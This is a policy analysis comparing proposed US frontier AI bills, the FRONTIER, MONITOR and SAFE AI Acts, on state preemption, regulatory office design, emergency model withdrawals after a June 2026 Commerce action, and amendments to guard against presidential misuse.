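The treatment of state laws changed most between July and December. The July text barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting, and its targets included the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, praised it for replacing a fifty-state patchwork with uniform standards. The AI law scholar Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had already judged the FRONTIER Act's longer predecessor, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far but harmful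 on balance because it overrode so much state law. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking it to make federal law a minimum that states could exceed.

The critics' view prevailed, at least in the drafts. None of the December versions overrides stronger state laws, so state officials, whom the president cannot dismiss, would keep enforcing those laws.

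In return, the July text would let state attorneys general opt in to receive safety reports and enforce the federal act's rules on transparency and verification, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress could sensibly keep that power and leave the states' own laws in place, despite the constitutional doubts about letting states enforce a federal statute.

### The FRONTIER Act's one-line office

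The July text creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. It has no section establishing an office, authorizes no money and gives no power to pay engineers more than civil service rates. Its only fees would help cover the cost of certain disclosure statements. Yet nearly every duty in the act falls to this officer. Within 180 days of the law's passage, the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verification organizations, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework triggers new obligations. By the same deadline, the officer must also set up a confidential channel for incident reports, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

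Critics doubt that an office that does not yet exist could do all this in six months. The Secretary would first have to find someone for the post. That person would then have to hire staff, consult the industry and publish three sets of rules for public comment. CAISI already has staff and experience with frontier models, but the July text does not mention it.

The predecessor draft was more generous. It formally established CAISI inside the Commerce Department under a director appointed by the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. It also authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, half the example commission's budget, and let CAISI pay technical experts above the standard federal scale. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports a gap of seven weeks between that draft and the FRONTIER Act, so haste may explain some of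 the omissions.

The comparison makes the older draft look slightly better than it was, because Congress would still have had to appropriate the $100 million. Losing the hiring power mattered more, because an office that cannot pay engineers competitively will struggle to judge the verification organizations it licenses.

Supporters reply that a frontier AI law should leave room to adapt. Freedman, the head of Fathom, endorsed the July bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, arguing that writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". On this view, the government needs only a small office to license competing verifiers, who would do the technical work and change their tests as models change. A Secretary with broad discretion could build that office around whichever experts were available and reorganize it without going back to Congress.

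Freedman's point is a good reason to leave the tests out of the statute, but not to leave out the office. The Secretary, and therefore the president, would decide whatever the statute leaves open about the office. If the law specifies no budget or staff, a Secretary could arguably comply by appointing one person with two assistants. A court could enforce the 180-day deadlines, but the continuing work of reading reports and supervising verifiers would have much less protection, as the dispute over the CFPB's staffing showed.

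It is less clear whether the post should require Senate confirmation. The president nominates the Commerce Department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Confirmation would give senators a say in the choice, but it would also let the president name an acting head under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act. Under the July text, the Secretary can appoint or remove the officer in a day. Confirmation is probably worth having for an officer with this much power, provided the statute names a career deputy to serve during any vacancy.

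Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is similarly mixed on the July bill. In its September letter, the coalition went further and asked for binding safety standards written by the government, but the revised bill still has none.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day government review, according to two members of Congress in Bloomberg Government (*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

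The order relied on cooperation, but the department could use export controls to compel compliance. It could make its decision without a vote or a published test result, and the law offered few ways to force it to explain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts overturn decisions an agency cannot justify. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims.

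The test of insulation is whether a president could stop a model in the same way because he merely disliked the company, and how soon anyone could tell that from a real emergency. Whether the department was right to act is a separate question, since a jailbreak that unlocked real help with a weapon would justify stopping a model first and explaining later.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold for that risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to that harm in one of a few ways, such as giving weapons help that is not otherwise publicly available. A Secretary would have had to explain how a single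 jailbreak met this standard, which would have been difficult if the flaws were minor and already known, as Anthropic maintained.

But a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, and it lasts 45 days. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so it could have ended before the Secretary had to make a full finding. A final order lasts another 90 days, so the two orders could keep a model withdrawn for 135 days, from 12 June to 25 October, before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $190 million for one violation over the 19 days, and willful violations would be crimes. Given these penalties, most companies would comply with an order before disputing it.

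The procedure would still have been very different. The department would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the flaw, unless the danger was too immediate to wait. The order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy. Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, followed by review in the federal trial court in Washington. Even a president acting out of spite would have had to give a written reason that a judge could check within weeks.

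The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". That clause might not have stopped the June action, because the department could still have used export controls by citing a different ground, such as keeping a sensitive technology from foreign users. The clause should cover any order that takes a model off the American market because of what the model can do, whatever law the order cites. Export controls could still govern sending a model's files abroad.

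A tighter clause can make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, partly because it arguably made this harder than it is now. Any rule that would have constrained the June decision has this effect to some degree, including the exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act. That clause is easier to defend when the procedure it leaves in place is fast, and a provisional order under the July text can be immediate.

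#### The MONITOR Act

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the bill would have made the June decision easier, because the government could have withheld approval beforehand instead of forcing a released model off the market. A withheld approval is also much harder for the public to see. In June, customers lost models they were using, and the dispute became public. When an approval is merely late, the only people who know may be the developer and the regulator, and the developer has a strong incentive not to offend an office that must also approve its next model.

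The verification organizations might limit this abuse. If a licensed organization had tested Anthropic's models and found the safeguards adequate, the regulator would have had to overrule it or find another reason. This protection depends on whether the organization can publish its findings without the regulator's permission and whether the regulator can revoke its licence for unwelcome results.

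#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later. During that period, the Secretary could stop a model before the government had written the standards the model was supposed to meet. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and promise due process. That wording might exclude a minor jailbreak, but a court would have little to compare it with.

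After 18 months, the department would find it harder to justify another halt like June's on weak evidence. Government evaluators would have tested the model before its release, so the department would have to explain why a flaw they had missed or accepted now required a halt. The evaluators might also find such a flaw early enough for the developer to fix it quietly.

A vindictive president could find the bill's power over the pace of development more useful than its emergency halts. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, or on the computing power and other inputs it uses. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. If CAISI set the limits company by company, a president could have it slow one developer and spare its closest rival, the kind of use Justice Gorsuch warned about. Limits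 that apply equally to every developer above a stated size would be much harder to misuse.

Meanwhile, the administration has continued to act without a statute. In early December, the White House's SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. A president can drop such a demand as easily as he made it, and nobody outside the government could sue to keep it in force.

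### Where each bill is strong and weak, and what to amend

June tested a president who wanted the government to act. A regulator must also withstand a president who wants it to do nothing.

The FRONTIER Act's best feature is its procedure for emergency orders, which sets a threshold, gives the Secretary the burden of proof, ends each order on a fixed date and sends every order to Congress. However, it limits only a president who wants to act. The Act's weakest feature is the office, because the whole verification system depends on it. If the Under Secretary never licensed a verification organization, the largest developers would have no one to retain. If a licensed organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could ignore it. The public might never know, because the July text exempts assessment reports from the Freedom of Information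 Act.

The most helpful amendment would be a section that establishes the office and funds it. Its key sentence could read, "For each fiscal year there is appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated, $100,000,000 for the Office of the Under Secretary." The more common wording, "is authorized to be appropriated", would not provide the money. The same section should set a minimum number of staff and name the career deputy who takes over when the post is empty. A second useful change, and an easy one, would be to send the verifiers' referrals to Congress as well as to the Secretary.

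MONITOR's best feature is that releasing a model requires approval, so a president who emptied the office of staff would also block releases by companies he favours. To help one of those companies, he would have to get its model approved, and others could examine that decision. The weakness is that the government could delay approval for a developer out of favour at no loss to itself, and the developer could lose a product as a result.

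Unless the final text already does so, an amendment should therefore require the regulator to decide within 60 days of receiving a verifier's report, publish its reasons, and refuse approval only for a failure documented in the report. If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer should be able to sue immediately. The court could order a decision, but a missed deadline should not count as approval. The amendment should also cover approvals, and require the regulator to publish a summary of the verifier's report with each one.

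The SAFE AI Act's most durable protection is its proposed rule holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the people harmed can bring these cases themselves, a president cannot drop the lawsuits or fire the plaintiffs. The prospect of damages would give even a developer the president favours a reason to test carefully. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they work better for a hacked company than for a mass catastrophe.

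The bill's weakest point is that the people who evaluate a model and the person who decides what happens to it would work for the same department. The Secretary could tell the evaluators what to test, move them to other work or keep their results private. The early emergency power is a smaller problem, because the Secretary can already get much the same result through export controls.

A law protecting the evaluators' jobs would probably fail in court, because their results would help decide whether a company may sell its product. Protecting their findings is safer. The evaluators should send each report to the congressional committees and the Secretary at the same time, and within 30 days publish an unclassified summary that the Secretary has no power to edit. A president could still allow the release of a model that had failed its tests, or block one that had passed, but Congress, the states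 and anyone suing the developer would have the results.
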